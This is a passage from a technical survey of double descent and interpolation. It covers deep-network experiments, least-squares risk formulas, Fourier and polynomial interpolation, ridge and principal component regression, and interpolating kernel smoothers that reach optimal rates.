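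*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) likewise dates double descent to at least 1989, but credits a paper from that year by Opper and co-workers. Belkin and colleagues did cite some of the earlier work, including a 1997 paper by Bös and Opper, for observations of the transition in neural networks, and Belkin's 2021 article acknowledges that the pattern had already been reported for linear models. Loog and colleagues grant that the 2019 paper went significantly further by adding two-layer networks and random forests. The "historical absence" is best understood as an absence from mainstream statistics, since researchers in physics and pattern recognition had already seen the peak in linear least squares, a standard statistical method.

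The older papers also contain evidence that the peak depends on the fitting criterion. In Duin's experiments, a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin, improved steadily with no peak. Opper and co-workers derived the same behaviour for a closely related classifier. However, changing the criterion does not always remove the peak. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, cites later work in which a squared version of the support vector machine's loss produces a peak, typically with more observations than features.

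### Model size, training time and sample size in deep networks

The earlier 2019 network had a single hidden layer. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the pattern in networks closer to those used in practice, including ResNets, which are deep image classifiers, and transformers trained to translate text.

The first was model size. They trained ResNets of increasing width on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data), after replacing 15% of the training labels with random wrong ones. Test error fell, rose to a peak near the width at which training error approached zero, and fell again. The most persuasive evidence that the peak is tied to this threshold is that it moved when the threshold did. More label noise, more training data and data augmentation (adding shifted and mirrored copies of the images) all make an exact fit harder, and each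 moved the peak towards larger models.

Test error followed a similar curve over training time. With 20% label noise, the test error of a large ResNet fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again. For a medium-sized network that could only just fit the data, test error followed an ordinary U-shaped curve and was lowest when training stopped early. For a small network, it kept falling. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reproduces the effect on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. It also tracks how sharply a network's output responds to small changes in its input, and this sensitivity falls, rises and falls again during training. This is consistent with the idea that smoother interpolants predict better, but the correlation does not establish causation.

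The third quantity was sample size. More data lowers the whole curve of error against model size but also shifts its peak to the right, so a model that was past the peak can end up at it. For some transformer sizes, a translation model trained on 18,000 samples did worse than the same model trained on 4,000. This is the learning-curve peak that Vallet and co-workers described, here in a modern network. Nakkiran and colleagues also reproduced it in a regression on 1,000 random Fourier features.

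Label noise strengthened all these effects. Without it, ResNets on CIFAR-10 showed only a plateau near the threshold, although a peak remained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Double descent over training time did not occur in any of the noiseless settings. Nakkiran and colleagues nevertheless argue that the root cause of the peak is a mismatch between the model family and the data, not noise, and that random labels are just a convenient way to create that mismatch. If a deterministic rule generated labels that looked random to the network, an ideal classifier could predict them perfectly, yet the network would show the same peak.

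Stopping training at the best point usually removed the peak, as one would expect if the network then never fits the training data exactly. The exception, again without added label noise, was ResNets on CIFAR-100, whose test error still peaked as model size increased, even with optimal stopping. These results support the suggestion by Belkin and colleagues that early stopping helped to conceal the double descent curve, but early stopping does not fully explain why the curve was missed.

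### Effective model complexity and its circularity

Parameter counts cannot describe a curve over training time, since the number of parameters does not change during training. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of samples on which its average training error is at most ε, and they set ε = 0.1. They conjecture that any change that raises this complexity lowers test error when the complexity is well below or well above the number of training samples, n. When the two are close, the change may lower or raise test error.

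The measure is partly circular, because one finds a network's effective complexity by training it on samples of different sizes and recording when the training error stops being small. A network whose complexity exceeds n therefore fits its data by definition. The only empirical claim is that test error behaves unusually when complexity is close to n. Even this is hard to refute, because Nakkiran and colleagues do not specify the width of the critical interval and allow test error to rise or fall within it. They acknowledge these gaps and describe the hypothesis as informal.

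Setting ε = 0.1 also causes a problem when labels are noisy. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a network that learns the true classes and ignores every wrong label has a training error of 0.1, so it counts as fitting its data, as does a network that has memorised the wrong labels. The measure cannot distinguish the two at that noise level, although only the second interpolates the data.

For random Fourier features the problem largely disappears, because the effective complexity is the number of features, which is known before training. For other models, Allerbo and Schön object that effective complexity is often impossible to calculate, especially when the model has far more parameters than data. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends the effective number of parameters to trained networks, and reports that on CIFAR-10 the effective number used at test inputs falls as model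 size passes the threshold. Curth and colleagues had earlier questioned whether p is the right axis even for random features.

### Theory for deep networks in 2026

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review rigorous results that describe the whole double descent curve for linear regression, random features and kernel methods. These results depend on the noise level and the spectrum of the data's covariance matrix, meaning how much the features vary in each direction. The peak occurs where the empirical covariance matrix becomes nearly singular and the variance of the estimator diverges. Experiments clearly show double descent in nonlinear deep networks, but Huang and Deng write that a complete theoretical account "remains elusive". Nakkiran and colleagues had called the mechanism in deep networks an open question seven years earlier.

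Partial progress has come from two directions. Some recent proofs follow a network through training and give conditions, on the sample size and the strength of the signal relative to the noise, under which its overfitting is benign. Other results concern networks whose layers become infinitely wide. Under a suitable scaling, the features of such a network barely change during training, so gradient descent performs kernel regression with a fixed kernel, and results about kernel regression carry over. Practical networks change their features as they learn, which Huang and Deng identify as the main thing the fixed-kernel theory cannot capture.

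## Least squares on a growing basis: polynomials, splines and Fourier series

In series and spline regression, we can keep adding basis functions after the model fits the training data exactly, so these methods can show the whole double descent curve. The random Fourier features model in the MNIST experiment is of the same kind. Because the fit has an explicit formula, we can work out what causes the peak and whether the error after it is lower than the error before it.

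### Why the error peaks at p = n

Let H be the design matrix, with n rows and p columns, whose entry in row i and column j is the value of the j-th basis function at xᵢ. Its singular value decomposition is

H = Σⱼ dⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ,

where the singular values d₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ … are positive if H has full rank, and there are as many of them as the smaller of n and p. The uⱼ are perpendicular unit vectors with n entries, and the vⱼ are perpendicular unit vectors with p entries. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularizaton*, writes the minimum-norm coefficients as

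θ̂ = Σⱼ (1/dⱼ)(uⱼ · y)vⱼ.

When p ≤ n, this is ordinary least squares. The noise in y has a component of variance σ² along every uⱼ. Dividing by dⱼ turns it into an error of variance σ²/dⱼ² in the coefficients along vⱼ. If h(x) is the vector of basis functions at a new input x, the variance of the prediction there is

σ² Σⱼ (h(x) · vⱼ)²/dⱼ².

One tiny singular value can make this sum very large. At a training input xᵢ, however, h(xᵢ) · vⱼ equals dⱼ times the i-th entry of uⱼ, so the factors of dⱼ cancel and the variance never exceeds σ². The amplified noise appears only between the data points, so a fixed-design analysis misses it.

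For example, take two responses, y₁ at x = 0.5 and y₂ at x = 0.6, and fit a straight line. The smallest singular value of the design matrix is 0.06. At x = 1 the line predicts −4y₁ + 5y₂, which has variance 41σ². Now add the function cos(10πx), which equals −1 at the first input and 1 at the second. The smallest singular value rises to 1.41, and the minimum-norm prediction at x = 1 becomes 0.08y₁ + 1.09y₂, with variance 1.2σ². The cosine fits the difference between the two responses with a small coefficient, whereas the line requires a steep slope. The added function introduces some bias. If the truth is f(x) = x, then without noise the line predicts exactly 1 at x = 1, and the three-function fit predicts 0.69.

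McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, uses a standard matrix theorem to show that this pattern holds generally. Adding a basis function cannot raise the smallest singular value while p < n and cannot lower it once p ≥ n.

For p < n, the smallest singular value of H is the minimum of ‖Hθ‖ over unit coefficient vectors θ. Adding a column cannot raise this minimum, because every old θ is still available with a zero in the new position. For p ≥ n, the smallest singular value is the minimum of ‖Hᵀu‖ over unit vectors u in ℝⁿ. Adding a column cannot lower this minimum, because it adds a non-negative term to ‖Hᵀu‖² for every u.

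The noise amplification 1/dⱼ² in the worst direction is therefore largest at p = n. The theorem does not give its size there, which depends on the basis and the inputs.

### The limiting risk with independent features

Suppose that the columns of H are independent features with mean zero and variance one, that y = x · β + ε, and that the signal strength r² is the squared length of β. Hastie, Montanari, Rosset and Tibshirani (2022), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, let n and p grow together with ρ = p/n fixed. The excess risk of the fit without a penalty then tends to

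σ²ρ/(1 − ρ) if ρ < 1,

r²(1 − 1/ρ) + σ²/(ρ − 1) if ρ > 1.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, prove an exact version for Gaussian features and finite n, and their proof shows where both terms of the second formula come from. The minimum-norm coefficients lie in the n-dimensional space that the rows of H span. For Gaussian features this space points in a uniformly random direction among the p dimensions, so it captures a share n/p of r² on average. The fit misses the rest, r²(1 − n/p), which is the squared bias. The noise adds σ²n/(p − n − 1), where n/(p − n − 1) is the expected sum of the 1/dⱼ². The expected risk is infinite at p = n − 1, n and n + 1.

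With σ² = 1 and r² = 5, the limits are as follows.

| ρ = p/n | Variance | Squared bias | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 |
| 1.1 | 10.00 | 0.45 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 4.50 | 4.61 |

A predictor that always answers zero has an excess risk of 5, so the model with ten times as many features as data points is barely better. Its variance is close to zero, but the minimum-norm solution has also shrunk away most of the signal. Past the threshold, the risk is lowest at ρ = r/(r − σ), or 1.81 here, where it equals 2rσ − σ² = 3.47, and then rises towards r². If the noise is at least as strong as the signal (σ ≥ r), the risk instead falls towards r² from above.

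The table has no first descent because, for ρ < 1, the model contains every relevant feature, so there is no bias for added features to reduce. Each row is a different problem, in which all p features matter and their total signal is 5, so the table does not show the effect of adding basis functions to one regression.

### The first descent and the order of the features

For the risk curve to descend twice, the small models must omit features that carry some of the signal. Belkin, Hsu and Xu fit only p of D features. When the features are independent, the omitted ones act as extra noise, so the formulas keep their form, except that σ² grows by the signal in the omitted features and r² shrinks to the signal in the included ones.

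Leaving features out is necessary for a first descent but not sufficient. If the p features are a random choice from the D, and D exceeds n + 1, the risk rises from p = 0 all the way to the threshold. Each new feature then explains too little to pay for the variance it adds. The first descent appears when the most useful features come first. Belkin, Hsu and Xu call this selection "prescient" and compare the two orders for D = 100, n = 40, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. In the prescient case the squared coefficients are proportional to 1/j². Their exact formula gives these excess risks:

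| p | Random order | Most useful first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 1.36 | 0.08 |
| 35 | 6.69 | 0.46 |
| 40 | infinite | infinite |
| 53 | 2.30 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

When the features are added in random order, it is best to use all 100. Belkin, Hsu and Xu prove that this holds whenever r²/σ² exceeds D/(D − n − 1), which is about 1.7 here, and the actual ratio is 25. When the most useful features are added first, 14 of them give an excess risk of 0.08. Past the threshold, the second descent reaches a minimum of only 0.40, near p = 53, and then the risk rises again.

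Both columns end at 0.63 because the final model is the same. The second descent ends below the first minimum in one column and far above it in the other only because the first minima differ. Belkin, Hsu and Xu associate random order with problems where features are plentiful and individually weak, as in image and speech recognition, and the prescient order with scientific work where people choose features carefully. Polynomials, splines and Fourier series are usually closer to the second case, because analysts start with low degrees, few knots or low frequencies, which carry most of the signal when the regression function is smooth.

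### Natural splines

Hastie demonstrated the peak with natural splines, which are cubic splines that are linear beyond the outermost knots. He simulated n = 100 observations with nine independent normal inputs and a signal variance three times the noise variance. The regression function was nonlinear and was not a sum of functions of single inputs. The fitted model was such a sum, with m spline functions for each input and therefore 9m + 1 parameters. He increased m from 1 to 30 and measured the error on 10,000 new observations.

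At m = 11 the model has 100 parameters and fits the data exactly. Test error began to rise almost immediately as m grew, reached about 2,000 near this threshold, and fell again as the number of parameters rose to 271. Hastie plotted the singular values of the design matrix for models with 100 or more parameters, and they grew with the basis, especially the small ones. He attributes the fall in test error to the shrinking norm of the coefficients, as Belkin and colleagues did for random features in 2019.

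### Fourier series

Belkin, Hsu and Xu also analysed a Fourier series on a circle of D equally spaced points. The data come from a random subset of about n points, and the basis is a random subset of about p of the D possible waves. The true coefficients are random, with equal expected size and a total signal of 1, and there is no noise. They proved that for p > n the error is unbounded near p = n and falls as p grows. A peak can occur on noiseless data because the waves outside the basis act as noise.

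Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, added noise and the missing case p < n. They also repaired a step in the earlier proof, which assumed that every choice of points and waves gives a matrix of full rank. With D = 4, two points and two waves can already give a matrix of rank one. Write ν = n/D and κ = p/D, and let σ² be the ratio of noise to signal at each point. As D grows, the squared error summed over the whole circle tends to

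1 − 2κ + (1 + σ²)κ(1 − κ)/(ν − κ) if κ < ν,

1 − 2ν + (1 + σ²)ν(1 − ν)/(κ − ν) if κ > ν.

The theory agreed with simulations at D = 512 and D = 1,024, with a quarter of the points observed and 50 random draws per setting. Past the threshold, the error is lowest at κ = 1, where every wave is in the basis. Its value there is 1 − ν + σ²ν. Xu and colleagues conclude that the large models typically have lower error when the noise is weak and that the small ones may have lower error when it is strong.

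Their formulas imply that the best model past the threshold beats the best model before it exactly when σ² < 1. The rows of the full Fourier matrix are orthogonal, so with all D waves in the basis the minimum-norm fit returns the observed value at each sampled point and zero at every other point. Its error is the signal at the unobserved points, 1 − ν, plus the noise copied at the sampled points, σ²ν. The fit therefore improves on the zero predictor only at the training points, and only if the noise there is weaker than the signal.

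No linear method could do better at the unobserved points, since random coefficients of equal size make the values at different points uncorrelated. The model therefore gives the extra error at the peak exactly but doesn't show whether a Fourier series with p > n predicts well. Xu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the coefficients decay in proportion to 1/j² and the largest enter first. The error curve then had a proper first descent, as in the Gaussian case, and they compare its behaviour past the threshold to tempered overfitting.

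### Polynomials and the Runge phenomenon

Numerical analysts have long known of a similar failure in polynomials that occurs even without noise. When a polynomial of degree n interpolates f(x) = 1/(1 + 25x²) at n + 1 equally spaced points on [−1, 1], it oscillates more and more violently near the ends of the interval as n grows, and its largest error goes to infinity. This is the Runge phenomenon. The polynomial has as many coefficients as there are data points, so it is at the interpolation threshold for every n. Least squares with a degree far below n avoids the problem.

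Wein and Wojtowytsch (2026), in *The Double Descent and Runge Phenomena in Overparametrized Polynomial Interpolation*, ask whether fitting a polynomial of degree far above n, with the smallest possible coefficients, also avoids the Runge phenomenon. The answer depends on the basis. Every basis for polynomials of degree up to p − 1 can produce the same set of curves, but the fitted curve with the smallest coefficients can differ from one basis to another.

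*Chebyshev polynomials* oscillate between −1 and 1 and are orthogonal under a weighting that emphasises the ends of the interval. The sum of squared coefficients is therefore essentially a weighted average of the squared function. This average is tiny for a function that is zero except for narrow spikes at the data points, and polynomials of high degree can imitate such a function. Wein and Wojtowytsch prove that for fixed data the minimum-norm interpolant tends to the zero function in mean square as the degree grows. The error therefore falls from the Runge peak only to the error of predicting zero everywhere, which is usually worse than that of a constant fitted to the data. If the number of equally spaced points goes to infinity first and then the degree does, the error vanishes.

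Legendre polynomials are orthogonal under the unweighted average, but their mean square shrinks in proportion to one over the degree. Wein and Wojtowytsch conjecture that the interpolant also tends to zero, but logarithmically. With 15 data points and degree 1,000, the fitted curves still roughly followed their targets.

The conjecture bears on an experiment in *Bayesian Double Descent* (Polson and Sokolov, 2025). They drew 20 observations of sin(5x) on [−1, 1], with a noise standard deviation of 0.3, and fitted Legendre series up to degree 50. Within the classical range, test error was lowest at degree 5. It peaked near degree 20 and fell again beyond 30. Polson and Sokolov infer that one can skip the search for the right degree, over-parametrise and "get a good model for free". However, they compare the error at degree 50 only with the peak, not with the error at degree 5. If the conjecture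 is right, raising the degree much further would eventually ruin the fit.

Wein and Wojtowytsch study the interpolating polynomial whose coefficients, in powers of x, have the smallest sum of absolute values. For functions f such as eˣ, whose power series has no negative coefficients, they prove that this polynomial recovers f, with an explicit error bound for a given number n of data points. Suppose the data points lie in [0, 1] and include both ends. Every power of x equals 1 at x = 1, so the coefficients of any interpolating polynomial add up to f(1). Their absolute values therefore add up to at least f(1), with equality only if no coefficient is negative. When the degree is high enough, interpolating polynomials with no negative coefficients exist, so the one with the smallest sum must be of this kind. All its derivatives are non-negative on [0, 1], so it increases from each data value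 to the next and cannot oscillate. If the m-th derivative of f is finite at 1 and m is at most n, the largest error is of order 1/nᵐ once the degree is high enough.

The condition on the signs seems to matter. For sin(3x)/(3x), whose power series alternates in sign, the high-degree interpolants in the experiments oscillated at the ends of the interval. Extra parameters can also introduce oscillations. With Chebyshev nodes, which crowd towards the ends, the ordinary interpolating polynomial converges for Runge's function. But with 15 such nodes and growing degree, the interpolants with the smallest power coefficients developed large oscillations near the ends.

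Interpolants in powers of x whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares converge to f if f extends to the complex unit disk as a power series with square-summable coefficients, and if the data points accumulate somewhere inside the disk. Runge's function does not meet the first condition because it is infinite at x = ±i/5, inside the disk.

In a companion article, Wein and Wojtowytsch divide the k-th Chebyshev polynomial by √(k^(2s) + 1), so high-degree terms need larger coefficients and add more to the coefficient norm. They report that double descent does arise in this basis for a Runge-type function sampled at equally spaced points. The rescaling favours smooth curves, much as the penalty in a smoothing spline does.

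All of these results concern exact data, so they do not show how much fitting noise harms prediction. They also do not prove that a very high-degree fit ever predicts better than the ordinary interpolating polynomial in cases where the latter converges. They do show that a small norm does not guarantee good prediction, since the smallest-norm interpolant in the Chebyshev basis does not follow the target function between the data points.

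### What removes the peak

A ridge penalty adds λ‖θ‖² to the squared training error, which changes the factor 1/dⱼ in the formula for θ̂ to dⱼ/(dⱼ² + λ). The noise variance along vⱼ becomes σ²dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + λ)², which is at most σ²/(4λ) however small dⱼ is. The fit no longer interpolates, and the shrinkage adds some bias.

Hastie gives a Bayesian argument that if the coefficients are independent normal draws with variance τ², the best penalty λ is σ²/τ². In the model with independent features, r² is spread over p coefficients, so λ = pσ²/r². The excess risk is then σ² Σⱼ 1/(dⱼ² + λ), summed over all p directions, with dⱼ = 0 for directions outside the span of the data. For σ² = 1 and r² = 5, its limit is 0.74 at ρ = 0.5, 1.59 at 0.9, 1.98 at 1.1, 3.11 at 2 and 4.59 at 10. The risk now rises with ρ and has no peak. The penalty reduces it from 10.45 to 1.98 at ρ = 1.1, near the threshold, but only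 from 4.61 to 4.59 at ρ = 10.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu credit the general result to Hastie, Montanari, Rosset and Tibshirani, who proved that the double descent shape disappears when the penalty is optimal. In the spline experiment, the curve for the optimally tuned ridge fit was fairly flat, with its minimum at about 20 parameters, a fifth of the sample size. An analyst who tunes the penalty in that setting has little reason to fit a model near or past the threshold.

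Principal component regression removes small singular values instead of damping them. It keeps only the k largest terms in the sum for θ̂, so its variance depends on 1/d_k² rather than on the smallest singular value. Since k cannot exceed n, the error also cannot descend a second time as k grows past n. Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön (2024) reach the conclusion stated in the title of their high-dimensional analysis, *No double descent in principal component regression*, which is cited in *Calibrated Principal Component Regression* (2025). The argument requires components computed from the sample itself. If the analyst fixed k directions before seeing the data, the method would be ordinary least squares on k features and could peak at k = n.

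A suitable design can also prevent the peak without any penalty. McKelvey fitted waves to ten equally spaced data points with a noise variance of 0.1, tested the fits halfway between the points, and averaged the error over 500 simulated datasets. When he added frequencies in steps of 1/30, the smallest singular value of H fell sharply and the error peaked at p = 10. When the first ten frequencies were multiples of 1/10, the columns of H were perpendicular and equally long, so all singular values were equal. The variance at any input is then σ²p/n for p up to n, so it is only σ² at the threshold. When the true function was a combination of those ten waves, the error on noisy data was lowest at p = n, and larger models did slightly worse because of added bias.

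The improvement comes from the match between the waves and the spacing of the inputs. Orthogonalizing an arbitrary basis would not help, because for p ≤ n the least-squares fit depends only on the span of the basis, which would stay the same. The singular values would become equal, but the new basis functions could be very large between the data points.

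## Kernel smoothers that fit every data point at optimal rates

Least squares on a growing basis fits noisy data exactly only once p reaches n, where its error is usually largest. Local averaging can also fit the data exactly, using weights that grow without limit near each data point. Until 2018, the only such smoother proven consistent was the Hilbert kernel estimate, whose excess risk falls only as 1/ln n. Two papers from June 2018 improved on it, and both eventually reached the fastest rate any estimator can have.

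### Linear interpolation on simplices

*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) begins with a method that has no singular weights. The method joins neighbouring training inputs to divide the input space into simplices, which are line segments when d = 1, triangles when d = 2 and tetrahedra when d = 3. A simplex has d + 1 corners, and exactly one linear function passes through the responses at those corners. The prediction at x is the value at x of the linear function for the simplex that contains x. In one dimension, the method connects neighbouring data points with straight lines.

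The prediction is also a weighted average of the d + 1 corner responses, with the weights that express x itself as an average of the corners. If x falls uniformly within the simplex, each squared weight has a mean of 2/((d + 1)(d + 2)), so the squared weights add up to 2/(d + 2) on average. The simplices shrink as n grows and the bias disappears, which leaves

limiting excess risk ≤ 2σ²/(d + 2).

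Belkin, Hsu and Mitra proved this for inputs spread uniformly over a convex polytope, with a smooth regression function and smooth noise variance. The limit is 0.67σ² in one dimension, 0.5σ² in two, 0.17σ² in ten and 0.02σ² in a hundred. For one-nearest-neighbour regression it is σ² in every dimension. The method is still not consistent, because each prediction uses only d + 1 responses, however large the sample.

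In classification the gap between the two rules is wider. Suppose d corners of a d-dimensional simplex have the correct label 0 and noise has flipped the remaining one to 1. Thresholding the interpolated value at 0.5 gives the wrong class only where the flipped corner has more than half of the weight, which is 1/2^d of the simplex. The one-nearest-neighbour rule is wrong on roughly 1/d of it. In ten dimensions these shares are about 0.1% and 10%.

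These results take n to infinity while d stays fixed, so they describe only the error from noise. The bias vanishes only when the simplices are small, which requires an enormous sample in high dimensions.

### Nearest neighbours with singular weights

The rest of the noise averages out only if the number of responses used in each prediction grows with n. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra's other method averages the responses of the k nearest neighbours with weights (r/‖x − xᵢ‖)^a, where r is the distance from x to its (k + 1)th nearest neighbour. A data point's weight goes to infinity as x approaches it, so the method interpolates for every k, whereas a plain average interpolates only at k = 1.

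Suppose that f changes by at most L times the distance to the power s, with s no larger than 1, and that a is below d/2. Then for uniformly distributed inputs

excess risk ≤ L² E[r^(2s)] + σ²(k e^(−k/4) + d/(c(d − 2a)k)),

where c depends on the shape of the region that the inputs fill. Apart from a term that is tiny for large k, this is the bound for plain nearest neighbours with a larger constant in front of σ²/k. Choosing k proportional to n^(2s/(2s+d)) gives an excess risk of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)), the best possible rate for functions of smoothness s.

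The first draft of Belkin, Hsu and Mitra's paper had a slower rate. They credit the improvement to Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov, whose optimal rate for a closely related smoother prompted them to look for a tighter analysis.

### The optimality theorem

Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov studied the Nadaraya-Watson smoother with the kernel

K(u) = 1/‖u‖^a if ‖u‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise.

A training input xᵢ within distance h of x gets the raw weight (h/‖x − xᵢ‖)^a, and inputs farther away get none. If no input lies within h, the estimate is 0. The estimate at a data point xᵢ is yᵢ, and it approaches yᵢ as x moves towards xᵢ.

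The cut-off matters as much as the singularity. Barzilai and colleagues prove that inverse-distance weighting without a cut-off overfits catastrophically for any exponent below d, because distant points have too much influence.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The exponent satisfies 0 < a < d/2.
- The noise has mean zero and a bounded variance at every input.
- The density of the inputs lies between two positive constants wherever it is not zero.
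- The regression function f has smoothness s, with 0 < s ≤ 2. For s up to 1, this means that |f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L‖x − z‖^s. For s above 1, f is differentiable and differs from its tangent plane at z by at most L‖x − z‖^s.

With the bandwidth h = n^(−1/(2s+d)), the expected squared error at x is at most a constant times n^(−2s/(2s+d)). For d = 2 this is n^(−1/2) when s = 1 and n^(−2/3) when s = 2. No estimator, interpolating or not, has a faster rate over all functions of the given smoothness.

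For s up to 1, the bound holds at every x in the support of the inputs, and also on average over new inputs if f is bounded. For s above 1, the density must also vary smoothly, and the ball of radius h around x must lie inside the support. The second condition is needed because near an edge, all the neighbours lie on one side of x, so a slope in f shifts their average. The published version added this condition, which the 2018 draft lacked.

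### How the proof works

Let N be the number of training inputs within h of x. Because the density is bounded below, N is at least of order nh^d, except with probability exponentially small in nh^d. The proof treats that exception separately, together with the case N = 0.

*Variance.* For fixed inputs the variance is σ² times the sum of the squared raw weights, divided by the square of their sum. Every raw weight in the ball is at least 1, so the sum is at least N and its square at least N². If the inputs spread evenly over the ball, a squared raw weight has the mean

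d ∫₀¹ u^(−2a) u^(d−1) du = d/(d − 2a),

which is finite exactly when a < d/2. The squared raw weights then add up to about Nd/(d − 2a), and the variance is at most about σ²d/((d − 2a)N), which is of order 1/(nh^d). This is the order for an ordinary kernel. The singularity enters the argument only through the requirement that the square of the kernel have a finite integral.

The same condition keeps the spikes narrow. One data point can outweigh all the others in the ball combined only if its raw weight is of order N, which requires it to lie within about h/N^(1/a) of x. The chance that any of the N points lies that close is about N × N^(−d/a) = N^(1−d/a). When a is below d/2, this is smaller than 1/N, so the spikes add less noise than remains after averaging N responses.

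Every training input with positive weight lies within h of x. For s up to 1, f at these inputs differs from f(x) by at most Lh^s. An average of these differences with non-negative weights is also at most Lh^s, so the squared bias is at most L²h^(2s), whether or not the kernel is singular.

For s above 1, the difference f(xᵢ) − f(x) is a slope term plus a remainder of at most Lh^s. The slope term can be as large as a constant times h, which would be too large, but the kernel gives equal weight to points on opposite sides of x, so the slope terms would cancel on average if the density were constant. A density of smoothness s − 1 varies by order h^(s−1) across the ball, which leaves an average slope term of order h × h^(s−1) = h^s. The squared bias is therefore again of order h^(2s), apart from a term of the same order as the variance.

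The excess risk is thus at most a constant times 1/(nh^d) + h^(2s). The two terms are equal when h^(2s+d) = 1/n, which gives the bandwidth in the theorem.

The proof bounds the error at new inputs directly, whereas much of learning theory bounds the gap between that error and the training error. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of statistical results, shows that a large family of these gap bounds can never fall below the noise level for rules that interpolate noisy data, because the bounds also apply to a fixed design, where the excess risk of such a rule equals the noise level.

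### A worked case

For 10,000 inputs spread evenly over the unit square, with σ² = 1, s = 1 and a = 0.5, the theorem's bandwidth is 10,000^(−1/4) = 0.1. A circle of that radius holds about 314 points.

The raw weights in the circle have mean d/(d − a) = 1.33 and mean square d/(d − 2a) = 2, so the variance is about 2/(1.33² × 314) = 0.0036. A plain average of the 314 responses would have a variance of 0.0032, so the singular weights raise the variance by about 12%.

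Among functions with L = 1, f(z) = ‖z − x‖ produces the largest bias at x because it rises with slope 1 in every direction from x. This bias is the weighted average distance from x to its neighbours, which is 0.6h. The next table repeats the calculation for other bandwidths.

| h | Points within h | Variance | Squared bias | Excess risk | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 28 | 0.0398 | 0.0003 | 0.0401 | 0 |
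| 0.05 | 79 | 0.0143 | 0.0009 | 0.0152 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 314 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0072 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1,257 | 0.0009 | 0.0144 | 0.0153 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 5,027 | 0.0002 | 0.0576 | 0.0578 | 0 |

The risk is U-shaped in h, as for any kernel smoother. All five estimators reproduce all 10,000 noisy responses through extremely thin spikes at the data points. At h = 0.1, a data point has at least half the total weight only within about 6 × 10⁻⁷ of itself, and all 10,000 spikes together cover about one part in 100 million of the square.

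### Training fit and smoothing as separate settings

Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov argue that people misread the textbook U-shaped curve when they take low training error as a sign of overfitting. In the table, increasing the bandwidth moves the estimator from too much variance to too much bias while training error stays at zero.

Varying the bandwidth cannot produce double descent, because the estimator interpolates at every bandwidth and so has no interpolation threshold to cross. The same is true of k in the nearest-neighbour version, which is the ordinary one-nearest-neighbour rule at k = 1 and still interpolates as k grows. Its test error has a single U shape in k, and the best k gives an interpolating rule that averages many responses.

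The effective number of parameters equals n for every interpolating smoother, so it cannot be used to choose the bandwidth h. The analyst has to evaluate bandwidths on data not used in the fit.

Training error can also change while the bandwidth stays fixed. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov point out that capping the kernel at some value κ controls how closely the estimator fits the data. With the cap, a training point has the raw weight κ in its own fitted value, against a total of about 419 for the other points in the circle when h = 0.1. Its share is about κ/(κ + 419), and the fit leaves the rest of the distance to yᵢ uncovered. Ignoring the small bias, this gives:

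| Cap κ | Weight on own response | Training error | Variance at a new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (box kernel) | 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.0032 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.0036 |
| 400 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.0036 |
| 4,000 | 0.91 | 0.009 | 0.0036 |
| none | 1 | 0 | 0.0036 |

Changing the cap moves training error from the noise level to zero but barely changes the variance at new inputs. The proof holds with the same constants for every cap of at least 1. A capped kernel is never larger than the uncapped one, so the integral of its square is no larger. It is still at least 1 throughout the ball, which is all the bound on the denominator requires. The bias bound holds for any non-negative weights.

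### Smoother functions and unknown smoothness

A smoother with non-negative weights cannot take advantage of smoothness beyond s = 2, because even a symmetric average has bias of order h² where f is curved. The standard remedy is local polynomial regression. It fits a polynomial to the data near each x by weighted least squares, with weights K((xᵢ − x)/h), and uses the polynomial's value at x as the prediction. The Nadaraya-Watson smoother is the degree-zero case.

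Chhor and colleagues used weights with a singularity. As x approaches xᵢ, the penalty for missing yᵢ becomes infinite, so the polynomial has to pass through that point. This argument requires enough other points nearby to keep the polynomial's coefficients bounded, so for degrees above zero the interpolation can fail, but only with probability exponentially small in n^(2s/(2s+d)).

The local polynomial estimator provably reaches the rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)) for any s > 0 when its degree is the largest integer below s. The kernel's square must again have a finite integral, so the exponent a must be below d/2. The noise must have slightly more than two finite moments, and the estimate is truncated at a bound based on the largest response. The theorem applies at every x in the support, including the edges, and does not require a smooth density. When the degree is at least one, the local fit accounts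 for the slope of f directly, so it does not rely on errors from neighbours on opposite sides of x cancelling out.

The best bandwidth depends on s, which analysts rarely know. Chhor and colleagues handle this by splitting the sample:

1. They fit local polynomials to one half of the data, one for each value of s on a grid, and keep the one with the smallest squared error on the other half. All the candidates have zero training error, so only the other half can rank them.
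2. The chosen estimator interpolates the half that it was fitted to. They repeat the procedure with the halves swapped and obtain an estimator that interpolates the other half.
3. They average the two estimators with a weight that varies continuously with x. It gives full weight to the first estimator at data points from the first half and full weight to the second at the remaining points.

The combined estimator is continuous and, with high probability, interpolates the whole sample. If the noise has light tails, it achieves the optimal rate for every s up to a limit chosen in advance, and its construction does not require s or L. Splitting the data affects only the constant in the rate, since each estimator still uses half of the data.

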